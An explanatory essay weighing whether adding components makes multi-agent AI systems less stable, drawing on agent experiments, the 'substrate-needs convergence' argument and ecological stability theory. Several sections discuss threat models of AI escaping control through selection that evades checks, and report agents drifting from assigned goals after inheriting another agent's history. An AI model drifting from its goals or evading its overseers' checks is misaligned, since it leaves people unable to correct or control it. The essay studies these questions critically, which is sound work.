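# Does Adding Components Make AI Systems More or Less Stable?

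## What the claim says, and what "stable" means

Developers now build many AI systems from several parts: language models that divide up a job, tools that those models call, and programs that carry messages between them. People who study such systems disagree about how adding parts affects stability. Some hold that every added part makes a system less stable, because it can interact with all the existing parts and there are soon too many interactions for a controller to track. Others point to ordinary engineering, where an extra part often keeps a machine working, as when a twin-engine airliner loses one engine and lands on the other.

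*Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of forum essays on self-sufficient machine ecosystems, presents the most sweeping version of the pessimistic view. In the discussion under a related post, *What if alignment is not enough*, a critic wrote that backup systems can cancel small errors before they compound, and a defender of the theory replied that added components bring "exponentially more degrees of freedom of interaction". This disagreement is hard to settle as stated, because "more components" and "stable" can each mean several things.

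### Agents and groups of agents

A component is any part that can fail or change by itself, such as a machine, a program module or one running copy of a language model. The most important component here is the agent, a language model that acts in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop formally. The model reads the task history and picks an action, usually a call to a tool such as a web search. The software adds the action and its result to the history, and the model picks again. An agent that handles refunds for an airline might look up a booking, read the fare rules, issue the refund and write to the customer. The paper counts such an agent as a single-agent system even if the model criticises its own work, because all the reasoning happens in one loop with one history.

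A multi-agent system has two or more such loops. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines it as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by ordinary code. A model's context is the text available to it when it writes. Separate contexts make the agents separate components. One agent can misread a document while the others do not, and information passes between them only through messages.

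A system's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom, and Kim and colleagues distinguish four. Suppose five agents have to report on a company merger. In an independent topology, each works alone, and a program joins the five results at the end. In a centralised topology, an agent called the orchestrator divides up the work. It assigns the regulatory filings to one agent and the news to another, then checks and combines their results. In a decentralised topology, no agent is in charge, and each sends its findings to all the others, usually over several rounds of debate. A hybrid topology has an orchestrator but also lets some of the agents message each other directly.

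The choice of arrangement has a large effect on whether interactions multiply. Five agents that talk only to an orchestrator need five links, and ten need ten. In the decentralised arrangement, five agents form ten pairs, and ten form 45. More links are not always worse, though. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports that, in experiments with faulty communication between agents, switching from other arrangements to a flat one, with neither a chain nor a hierarchy, rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs. Switching to a different language model rescued at most 4.5%.

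### Three kinds of scale

Builders can make a system bigger by adding components, such as using five agents instead of one. They can also keep the same number of components but put a larger model in each, one with more parameters (the numbers set during training). Or they can run the same components for longer, with more turns of the loop or more rounds of debate.

The forum argument conflates two of these when it treats greater intelligence as a matter of having more information-processing components. A larger model has more parameters, but in ordinary use no parameter fails or changes by itself, so the model is still one component. Evidence about whether larger models behave more steadily therefore doesn't directly show what happens when a second agent joins the first.

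Experiments that vary the number of agents and the length of the run separately find that the two affect performance differently. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) did this for debates on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose as the group grew to four agents and fell beyond that, while extra rounds made two-agent debates worse and had no noticeable effect on larger groups. In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which concerns broad searches for information, a single small model soon stopped improving with more turns because its context filled up. Adding parallel subagents then improved performance somewhat further, until it began to decline at ten. A study that increased agents and turns together would not show either pattern. In a pipeline, where each agent hands its output to the next, the two are hard to separate even in principle, because adding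 a stage also adds a step.

### Five kinds of stability

Ecologists have argued for decades over whether diverse ecosystems are more stable, and by 1997 they had come up with about 70 concepts of stability. Five concepts are enough for discussing AI systems.

Recovery is the return of a system to its earlier state after a disturbance. In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a network in which neighbouring agents review each other's work, then degraded some of the agents so that they gave bad answers in the correct format. When an agent's scores stay low, the network first sends all its output to a committee of two reviewers and later stops routing tasks to it. Occasional probe tasks show whether the agent has improved, and if it has, it returns to normal work. The researchers could therefore measure how many tasks pass before the network isolates a bad agent, whether the agent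 stays isolated while it is bad, and how long it takes to come back. Recovery in this design depends on the additional agents, because an agent on its own has no neighbours to detect that it has gone wrong.

Reliability is the probability that the whole system does its task correctly. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 120 arithmetic word problems to a pipeline of four agents, which in turn extracted the facts, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. With the open model Qwen3-14B used for all four agents, the pipeline got 57% of the problems right, while a single direct call to the same model got 83% right. The single call was also clearly more accurate with two of the three other models they tried. With the third, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

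Consistency means getting the same result when the same run is repeated. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each of their tasks five times, including simulated customer-service requests in which an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Four successes in five give 0.36. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, so an agent that always wrongly refuses a refund is perfectly consistent and completely unreliable. Across the 15 models they tested, consistency was low. (Their own use of "reliability" is wider than the one above: it averages consistency with robustness to altered conditions and with how well an agent predicts its own failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists recoverability as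 a further dimension for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.)

Agreement means that the members of a group reach one common decision and keep it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a single number. The agents had no preference about which number was chosen, but the groups still did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls and timeouts rather than agreement on a corrupted value.

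A system has goal stability if it keeps the same aims over a long time. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions instead. The drift score was 0 if all the money stayed in stocks that served the assigned goal and 1 if none did. Over 30 steps, only the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted to any extent. The researchers then had other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted drift on their own, continued the drift they inherited. The models date from 2025 and the stock-market runs used only ten random seeds each, so the list of which models resist drift is of limited use now. The more durable finding is that an agent's goal stability in isolation did not predict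 its stability after it inherited another agent's history.

A system can become more stable in one of these senses and less stable in another. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of a model that debated a question with three copies that reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. On questions where the copies had at first disagreed, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous after twelve rounds, against about 36% of the groups that did not communicate. Accuracy hardly changed. After three rounds, the debaters' majority answer was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on their initial answers for two of the models, and the difference was indistinguishable from zero for the third. The share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points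 higher with debate than without.

If a system accepts unanimous answers and sends split votes to a person who always gets them right, its only errors are the unanimous ones, so debate lowers its reliability by those 3.1 to 7.4 points. A rise in agreement therefore can't be taken as evidence of a rise in reliability. The result isn't evidence that adding agents does harm, because there were three components throughout. The models were also small (8 to 10 billion parameters), and the size of the effect may well differ in larger ones.

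### Coupling, redundancy and modularity

Coupling is how strongly a change in one component changes another. Bu and colleagues varied it in their four-agent pipeline after planting a wrong intermediate result in the first agent's output. When each later agent could see only its predecessor's output, the pipeline kept between 23% and 37% of its fault-free accuracy with three of the four models. When the later agents could also read the original problem, it kept about 70%. The number of agents, their order and the fault were the same in both cases, so the number of components can't explain the difference.

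Redundancy means having more components than the task needs, so that some can fail. For example, three agents might answer the same question and the majority decides, or a second agent might stand by in case the first stops responding. The benefit depends on the components failing at different times or in different ways. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same base model, or given the same prompts, tend to make the same mistakes. It cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. When a shared fault or condition makes several components fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The risk is especially high for software agents because the easiest way to add one is to start another copy of an existing one.

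Modularity is the division of a system into groups with strong links inside each group and few links between groups. One of Anthropic's examples is a customer-support agent that needs the status of an order. If it looks the order up itself, more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history (tokens are the word fragments models read and write) stay in its context and distract it from the customer's technical problem. A separate lookup agent can read the history and pass on 50 to 100 tokens. Anthropic advises drawing the boundaries so that closely connected work, such as writing a feature and writing its tests, stays inside one agent. It describes an experiment in which separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. In the same article, Anthropic gives advice on both sides of the dispute, warning that every additional agent is another potential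 point of failure but also recommending adding one to check the others' output.

### What would count as evidence

A fair test of the claim keeps the task, the model, the tools, the topology and the total compute fixed, changes only the number of components, and measures stability in one named sense. Compute is the hardest of these to keep fixed. Anthropic estimates that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and a model that reasons at greater length often does better whether it works alone or in a team. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave one agent and several kinds of team the same budget of reasoning tokens, on questions that require chaining several facts together. Each team split its budget among its members, so each of k workers in a sequence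 got 1/k of it. At every budget except the smallest, which left too little room for useful reasoning, the single agent scored highest or was statistically tied with the system that did. Kim and colleagues also matched tools, prompts and compute.

The question is also unsettled in theory. Tran and Kiela prove that messages drawn from a context cannot carry more information about the answer than the context itself, so a single agent that reads the whole context can always do at least as well as a multi-agent system. Their proof assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its context, but real models don't do this. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a competing proof that the relative advantage of a multi-agent system grows with the depth and width of the task.

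Extra compute usually helps, so when an experiment lets compute rise with the number of agents, a fall in stability is strong evidence for the claim, but a rise may be due to the extra compute. At equal compute, stability that keeps falling as components are added supports the claim, and stability that holds or rises counts against it. A curve that rises to four agents and then falls, like the one for debate, contradicts both sides if they mean their claims to hold for every system.

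Tests of recovery also need a deliberate disturbance and an undisturbed run of the same system at the same size. Without the undisturbed run, a system that already performed poorly can look robust. When each agent in Bu and colleagues' pipeline saw only its predecessor's output, Llama-3.1-8B kept two-thirds of its accuracy after the planted error, more than any other model. But it had solved only 20% of the problems without the error.

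## The argument that interactions outgrow control

The philosopher Forrest Landry developed the most ambitious argument that AI systems escape control as their components multiply. He set it out in the dialogue *No People as Pets*, which *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarises for lay readers. Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have since explained and defended it in forum posts under the name "substrate-needs convergence". A system's substrate is its physical material, such as silicon and metal for machines. The theory is that a sufficiently advanced AI will gradually change toward whatever helps its own hardware and software persist and spread, and that this will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things. This is a claim about goal stability, because the machines could keep working and even growing after losing the aims their designers gave them.

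The theory concerns systems far beyond present ones. *Limits to Control*, a collection of posts on the subject, defines a fully autonomous AI as an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning from its environment and maintains itself without humans or other organic life. Such an assembly would have to include mines, power stations and chip factories as well as computers. Petillo's summary, *What if alignment is not enough*, has nine steps, several of them about whether machines and living things can share a planet. The part that bears on components comes down to four premises:

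1. More capability requires more components.
2. The possible interactions among components grow faster than the number of components.
3. A controller can track and correct only some of the effects of those interactions.
4. The untracked effects accumulate, and selection favours those that help the components behind them to persist or multiply.

Petillo's own wording of the point about control is stronger. He holds that keeping the original goals would take more control than any type of system could have. Ellen and other commenters agreed that this is the crux.

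### Counting the interactions

A system of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten components have 45 pairs and 100 have 4,950, so the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of components. Some effects depend on three or more components at once. For example, two agents might each make a harmless change to a program, and the program might fail only when a third agent deploys both changes. Because each component can be either in or out of a group, n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, of which 1,013 contain at least two components. Adding an eleventh component adds ten pairs but doubles the number of subsets. Ellen's remark that degrees of freedom grow "exponentially" is therefore correct for subsets but wrong for pairs.

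Either kind of growth is a problem for a controller that has to monitor every interaction. Suppose each component adds enough capacity to monitor five pairs. Ten components can cover all 45 of their pairs, but 100 components can cover only 500 of 4,950, about 10%, and 1,000 can cover about 1%. If every subset needs its own monitoring, capacity runs short much sooner.

In *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, Petillo expresses the dilemma as y = xᵃ − xᵇ, where x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world (positive is good). The exponent a represents how fast the control system's power grows, and b represents how fast the things that need controlling grow. When x is above 1, the larger exponent determines the sign of y, and even a small difference between the exponents has a large effect when x is large. With a = 1.9 and b = 2, y is about −21 when x is 10 and about −3,690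 when x is 100. But the formula gives no reason to think that b is larger, and swapping the two values would make both results positive.

### Which interactions matter

These are counts of possible interactions. Many never occur because the components cannot affect each other, as when agents can talk only to an orchestrator. Many others occur but do not change the outcome.

The number of interactions in a system matters less to its predictability than whether disturbances cancel or amplify each other. Petillo's own example is the contrast between a gas in a closed container and three bodies orbiting each other in space. A litre of air has more than 10²² molecules and more than 10⁴⁴ pairs of them, but their movements average out, so anyone who knows the temperature and density can calculate the pressure. The three bodies form only three pairs, yet their paths are unpredictable over long periods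 because small errors in the measured positions grow exponentially. The ecologist Robert May's stability condition for large random systems likewise depends on the strength and density of the links as well as the number of parts. Petillo asks whether the world in which an advanced AI acts is more like the gas or the three bodies, but he does not try to prove the answer.

A controller also doesn't have to follow every interaction to keep a result within bounds. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules, because it measures one quantity, temperature, that sums up their behaviour. But it would not detect carbon monoxide leaking from the boiler. I think the argument is best read as a worry about effects like this, which matter but which nobody has arranged to measure.

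Defenders of the theory also appeal to impossibility results. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) cites the physicist David Wolpert's conclusion that "no device can control itself" and that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. Wolpert proved this for a very demanding, idealised kind of control. The result already applies to one or two devices, so it gives no reason to expect control to get worse as components are added.

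A proof that did depend on complexity would help the theory more. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators, acknowledges that nobody had yet written such a theorem in mathematical notation. In it, the researcher Anders Sandberg proposes a toy model in which functions on strings of bits represent the AI and its control system. The "hashier" a function is, the more thoroughly it mixes its inputs, and the aim is to find when the control system can no longer keep the output acceptable. The reading list for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, planned for June 2025, still listed a paper on control limits by Sandberg and two co-authors as forthcoming. Even a successful proof would leave open the empirical question of whether real AI systems mix information as thoroughly as the functions in the model.

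### Whether small errors compound

In the main objection under Petillo's post, the critic accepts that some error is nearly inevitable but denies that small errors must build up until the system fails. People are flawed and limited, but they run many systems with very low failure rates. They can avoid operating at the edge of their abilities and spend extra resources on safety. Designing such protections takes intelligence, so the critic expects a superintelligent AI to find control easier than people do.

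Ellen agrees that engineers make very complicated systems work, that computers reliably correct single-bit errors, and that backups work well in aeronautics. But he points out that an aircraft's code does not keep changing as it flies. He argues that the critic can be right about a self-maintaining, learning system only if either no process selects for errors that lead toward failure, or the system's controls can find and correct all such errors fast enough. Ellen thinks both are false. An ordinary error is as likely to disappear as to spread, but an error that helps a component get copied will become more common.

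Another comment in defence of the theory cites the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, even though the company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it. The accident is good evidence that small lapses can combine to get past several layers of control, but it is weak evidence for selection because the fault, a set of missing bolts, did not replicate.

The amount of checking needed to stop an error that does spread depends on how much faster it gets copied than the ordinary version. Suppose a variant of some component gets copied 1% faster. Without checks, a variant that starts as one component in a million will make up half the population after about 1,400 rounds of copying. If checks remove a fraction c of the variant's copies in each round, its numbers relative to the ordinary version change by a factor of 1.01 × (1 − c) per round. This factor is below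 1 if c is at least 0.01, so the variant will die out even if the checks miss 99% of its copies each round. A variant that gets copied twice as fast dies out only if the checks remove more than half of its copies each round.

Control can therefore be far from complete and still overcome selection, as long as the checks have some chance of catching each harmful variant. The argument is strongest for variants that the checks can never catch. *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (Remmelt Ellen, 2025) gives a reason to expect such variants, which is that selection acts through all of the components' physical interactions with their environment, while a control program acts only through digital processing. The checks also add to the selection, because they remove only the variants they can detect. Still, an effect large enough to endanger people would probably become measurable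 at some point. The disagreement is then about whether it would become measurable early enough to be reversed.

Some researchers reply that evolution is too slow and crude to beat an intelligent designer, since it took about four billion years to produce humans. In *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, Ellen agrees that evolution is slow and crude but answers that it is a physical process, not just an algorithm that someone could replace with a better one. This answers the objection about crudeness better than the one about slowness, because if a variant needs thousands of rounds of copying to spread, the system has thousands of chances to detect it.

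In his follow-up post, *Lenses of Control* (2024), Petillo instead allows that the critics may be right about the errors engineers usually deal with, where a system deviates from a goal in a domain its designers understand. The theory concerns consequences the designers never considered. For example, engineers have mostly stopped jet aircraft from crashing, but have put much less effort into controlling what aviation does to society. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites aircraft safety as proof that AI will keep its goals. But it also weakens the link between the number of components and loss of control, because another of Petillo's examples, the plough, has very few parts and still contributed to dense populations, social hierarchy and large-scale war.

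### The case for very stable goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They leave open whether anyone will or should build such institutions.

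In this scheme, additional components keep the goals stable. The institution stores its goals digitally, perhaps as entire artificial minds that can judge new cases, and keeps many copies. Random damage can then change a piece of data only by hitting most of its copies, and the chance of that falls exponentially as copies are added. Redundant hardware can protect computation in the same way, with an overhead per operation that grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. If the copies are spread across the Earth, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

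Error correction of this kind ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. As Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prevent changes that arise from correct processing, such as a shift in an AI's values caused by what it has learned. They propose further measures for those changes. For a difficult decision, the institution can start fresh copies of the original AI, describe the situation differently to each, and compare their judgments. It can frequently reset AIs whose work needs little memory. An AI engineer that must think about a design for a long time can work under supervisors that have spent much less time on it and must approve each result. If the drift is random, a majority vote among AIs with slightly different backgrounds can remove it. If a particular argument keeps changing the AIs' judgments, the institution can keep them away from it and, in the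 extreme case, halt philosophical and technological progress.

This arrangement also avoids much of the growth in interactions that the pessimists count. If each AI answers to one supervisor, n AIs need only about n supervisory links, however many pairs they form. The arrangement doesn't remove side effects outside those links, such as the physical ones that concern Ellen.

The authors attach substantial conditions. AGI must exist, and someone must have solved the problem of giving it the intended goals. The authors think a simpler version of that problem would be enough, because the AIs would not need to be superhuman or to compete with less carefully built ones. The computers must use discrete numbers, and their errors must be sufficiently independent. The authors consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor that hits a whole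 computer. The institution also needs uncontested military and economic dominance, at least at the start, to resist outside threats for so long. Even then, an alien civilisation or the exhaustion of usable resources could end it.

Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure about aligning the AIs and preventing drift, and say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely.

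Both arguments can start from an AI with the intended goals, and both sides accept that correcting bits does not prevent changes due to learning. Ellen asks whether backups still work when the running code keeps changing. Finnveden and colleagues answer, in effect, that the institution can stop the code from changing very much. That answer is reasonable for an institution willing to give up growth and discovery, but much less convincing for the kind of system Landry, Ellen and Petillo have in mind, which must keep learning to maintain itself in a changing world.

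### What present systems can test

The premise that capability requires more components is false as a general rule. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, single agents mostly matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget. The premise is more plausible for a self-sufficient machine economy, since no single machine can mine ore, refine it and make chips.

The number of possible interactions can be calculated from the number of components, but researchers have to measure which ones matter. They can alter one component's output and record which other components change. Bu and colleagues ran a small version of this test when they planted an error. Repeating the test with 10, 20 and 40 agents would show whether the number of influential links grows in proportion to the number of components, the number of pairs or something larger.

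Limits on control are partly testable too. Researchers could plant faults in systems of increasing size, expand the monitoring in proportion, and measure the share of faults it catches. *GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's interaction with a single generative model as a control process and offers an algorithm for estimating what the person can get the model to produce. No set of experiments could establish Petillo's stronger claim, because it covers every possible controller.

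Selection is the hardest premise to test on AI systems now in use, because it needs components that copy themselves and pass on their differences. *Evolving AI* (2026) lists several simulations that already have such components, including Tierra and Avida, in which pieces of code mutate, reproduce and compete. An experimenter could add a checker to one of these simulations and count the variants it has to catch. Researchers disagree about whether evolving AI is already a threat outside simulations. The blogger prior probability, in *Is evolvable AI a threat?* (2026), points to two *PNAS* papers that take opposite sides, one by Victor Müller and colleagues and the other by Maarten Boudry. The goal drift that Menon and colleagues observed passed from one agent to the next, but only because the researchers handed over the history. Nothing made drifted histories more likely to be copied than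 others.

On the optimistic side, the condition about discrete numbers already holds for almost all AI systems, but independence is more doubtful because language models tend to share mistakes. The results on inherited drift give some support to resets, which would discard the drifted history. They also fit a warning from Finnveden and colleagues that an AI testing another may itself drift if it sees the same information. A useful next experiment would be to give the supervising model only a short summary of the history and test whether it keeps to the goal.

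## When randomly connected systems become unstable

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May found a formula for whether a small disturbance will die out or grow in a system whose components affect one another at random. Counting the possible interactions does not show this. The formula is the best mathematical support for the view that larger systems are less stable, where stability means recovering from small disturbances.

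Most ecologists then believed the opposite, that "complexity begets stability", as Dunne puts it in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*. The idea goes back at least to 1880. In 1955 Robert MacArthur argued that a food web becomes more stable as energy gains more routes through it. Charles Elton later pointed out that mathematical models of one predator and one prey fluctuate noticeably. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* notes that this implied models with more species would be steadier, but nobody had tested that.

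### Gardner and Ashby's simulations

In *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968), Mark Gardner, working with the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, used a computer to test the stability of randomly connected systems of two to ten variables. Without links to the others, each variable would return to its resting value. Gardner gave the links random strengths between −1 and 1 and varied the share of possible links that were present.

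Larger systems needed a larger share of their possible links missing to be stable. A two-variable system had a 75% chance of being stable with 12% of its possible links missing. For the same chance, a four-variable system needed 58% missing, a six-variable system 74% and a ten-variable system 83%. Small systems lost stability gradually as Gardner added links, but ten-variable systems lost it abruptly. Almost all of them were stable when more than about 85% of the links were missing, and almost all were unstable when fewer were.

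Gardner and Ashby published simulations of the same kind in a short note in 1970. May then looked for a formula for the point at which systems too large to simulate become unstable.

### May's condition

Suppose a system has a resting state, and let xᵢ be the distance of component i from its resting value. After a small disturbance, the deviations change approximately as follows:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

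The term −xᵢ is self-damping, which by itself shrinks a component's deviation by about 63% in each unit of time. The number aᵢⱼ is the coupling from component j to component i.

Some patterns of deviation keep their shape while they grow or shrink. Each has a rate, called an eigenvalue, which may be a complex number if the pattern oscillates. The pattern shrinks if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative and grows if the real part is positive. Because any small disturbance is a mixture of these patterns, the system is sure to recover only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

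Coupling can overcome damping even in a system of two components. Suppose each component pushes the other with strength 0.5, and both start with the same deviation. Damping shrinks each deviation at a rate of 1, but the push from the other component cancels half of that, so the disturbance dies out at a rate of 0.5. If the strength is 1.5, the push exceeds the damping and the disturbance grows, although either component would recover on its own.

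For a large system, May chose the couplings at random. Let S be the number of components and C the probability that one component affects another. The strengths of the links have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. When S is large, the eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane, centred on −1 with a radius of σ√(SC). They all have negative real parts if the radius is less than 1, so the system almost certainly recovers if

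σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if σ√(SC) is greater than 1. The square root appears because positive and negative pushes partly cancel. A component receives pushes from about SC others, and the typical size of their sum is σ√(SC) rather than σSC. Roughly speaking, the system recovers if this combined push is weaker than the component's own damping. May derived the formula for large systems, but it came within 30% of Gardner and Ashby's results even for four variables.

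The table applies the condition to systems with σ = 0.2.

| Components (S) | Share of pairs linked (C) | Links per component (SC) | σ√(SC) | Small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.63 | dies out |
| 250 | 0.1 | 25 | 1.00 | threshold |
| 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 1.10 | grows |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.63 | dies out |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.63 | dies out |

With 100 components, the slowest-decaying pattern halves in about 1.9 units of time. With 300, the fastest-growing pattern doubles in about 7.3 units. In these rows, each component affects a tenth of the others, so each new component adds links to the existing ones. In the last two rows, each component has ten links regardless of the system's size. Stability then depends only on whether σ is below 1/√10, or about 0.32.

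*Dynamical Behaviour of a Large Complex System* cites a proof by Cohen and Newman that May's criterion can fail if the random matrix changes with size other than by rescaling. Thinning out the links is such a change, so the last two rows are approximations and do not follow from May's theorem.

May's result also implies that the damping needed for stability grows much more slowly than the pair counts in the forum argument suggest. If the self-damping has strength d instead of 1, the stability condition becomes σ√(SC) < d. A system that grows a hundredfold at constant C and σ has about 10,000 times as many pairs but needs only ten times as much damping. If the number of links per component stays constant instead of C, the system needs no additional damping.

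### How large ecosystems stay stable

Real ecosystems contain many species and persist, so they must differ from May's random systems in some way. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) quotes May's call to explain the "devious strategies of nature" that produce stability.

Stability depends partly on how the two species in each pair affect each other. A random system includes pairs that help each other, pairs that harm each other, and pairs in which one gains and the other loses, like a predator and its prey. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, derived separate stability conditions for systems with different kinds of pairs. With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a random system can have about 40 species before it becomes unstable. A system of predator–prey pairs can have about 300, while a system in which the species in each pair either help each other or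 harm each other can have only 14.

A predator–prey pair forms a correcting loop because extra prey feed more predators, which then reduce the number of prey. When both effects in a pair have the same sign, the loop amplifies deviations instead. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, gives the adjusted condition for stability as σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair. ρ is zero in May's systems and about −0.64 in the predator–prey example. As ρ approaches −1, the left side approaches zero, so a system whose paired effects are nearly equal and opposite can be arbitrarily large and still be stable.

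Thorne also describes a stability test for a particular system, whose links need not be random. The test measures a disturbance by the sum of the squares of all the deviations. If one species raises another exactly as strongly as the other lowers it, their effects on this sum cancel, however strong they are. Only imbalances within pairs can make the sum grow. The system is sure to recover if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of imbalances, which measures their combined effect, is smaller than the weakest self-damping.

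Systems become unstable with far fewer links when every effect is positive, because the effects can't cancel out. The combined effect on a component grows in proportion to the number of links instead of its square root. If every link has a strength of +0.2, the system reaches the threshold at five links per component, compared with 25 when the signs are random and σ = 0.2.

Modularity is a less dependable remedy. May suggested that dividing a system into blocks would help, and gave the example of 12 species with 15% of the possible links. Such a community had almost no chance of being stable, but arranging the links in three separate blocks of four species raised the chance to 35%. May's formula does not predict this gain, because the number of species times the fraction of possible links is 1.8 for both the whole community (12 × 0.15) and each block (4 × 0.45). The gain probably comes from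 the small size of the blocks, since very small systems have no sharp threshold and some stay stable where the formula predicts instability.

Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) studied much larger communities in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* and found that modularity makes them more stable only in some cases. They divided 1,000 species into two groups and moved links from between the groups to inside them, keeping the total number of links constant. This made the communities moderately more stable when the groups were about equal in size and the average effect of one species on another was negative. When the average effect was zero or positive, it made no difference with equal groups and made the communities less stable with unequal groups.

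May's formula explains part of this. Moving links inside two groups of equal size leaves each species with as many links as before, but if the groups differ in size, species in the larger one end up with more. Herbert Simon saw an advantage in modular systems that this calculation leaves out, since a disturbance may stay mostly inside one module for a while.

May also assumed that the resting state exists and that all components respond at the same speed. Stone (2018), in *The feasibility and stability of large complex biological networks*, studied models in which a species' growth depends on its own population. In these models, if the random interactions are stable by themselves, the whole community is stable too, as long as every species has a positive population at the resting state. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) lets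 the speeds differ and finds that this can stabilise some systems that would otherwise be unstable.

### Evidence from real ecosystems

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, calculated the stability of 116 food webs, each with 6 to 54 species, from data on diets, biomass and growth. Stability was unrelated to the number of species, the share of species pairs that were linked or the variation in link strength.

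The researchers then shuffled or replaced parts of the data to find out why. Most links in the real webs were weak, and a few were very strong. When the researchers replaced these strengths with normally distributed ones, more complex webs were less stable, as May's formula predicts. Removing the correlation between each predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator also made more complex webs less stable, but the relationship was weaker. Webs with more links per species also tended to have weaker links, which partly offset the effect of complexity.

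The finding about weak links seems to conflict with Allesina and Tang's calculation that many weak links make large predator–prey systems less stable when σ stays the same. Jacquet and colleagues think system size explains the difference, because the theory describes very large systems and a few strongly linked species can dominate a small one. Their evidence is indirect, because they calculated recovery from models that assume each food web is in balance, and they had no measurements of self-damping within species.

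Field experiments have tested a different kind of stability, steadiness from year to year. In *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) sowed 168 plots in Minnesota with between 1 and 16 species and measured plant growth for ten years. They defined stability as a plot's average growth divided by its standard deviation over time. The 16-species plots were about 70% more stable than the single-species plots. But individual species varied more in the diverse plots.

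*The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity* (Tilman, 1999) shows how adding species can make a community's total biomass steadier while making each species less steady. Suppose N equally common species share a fixed total biomass and vary independently. If the variance of each species is proportional to its average biomass raised to the power z, the total is N^((z−1)/2) times as steady as a single-species plot, and each species is N^((z−2)/2) times as steady as it would be alone. Both effects therefore occur whenever z is between 1 and 2.

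The grassland experiment gave z = 1.6. For 16 species, the formulas predict that the total will be 2.3 times as steady and individual species only 0.57 times as steady. The measured total was only about 1.7 times as steady, presumably because real species experience the same weather and some are much more common than others. The diverse plots also produced more biomass, which raised their ratio of average to variation, so averaging explains only part of the gain.

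These results are compatible with May's, which concerned whether all the populations return to a resting state. In 1973 he suggested that properties of a whole ecosystem would be steadier than those of single populations, but other ecologists overlooked the remark. Similarly, the average forecast of a group of AI agents might stay steady while individual agents keep changing theirs.

### The same threshold in neural networks

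In 1988 the physicists Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers found May's threshold in a model of a brain-like network. It has N neurons, all connected to one another by random positive and negative weights. The activity hᵢ of each neuron follows an equation like May's:

dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼφ(hⱼ)

The weights Jᵢⱼ have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of J/√N. The function φ is S-shaped, so a neuron's output levels off when its activity is large. The slope of φ at zero is g, called the gain.

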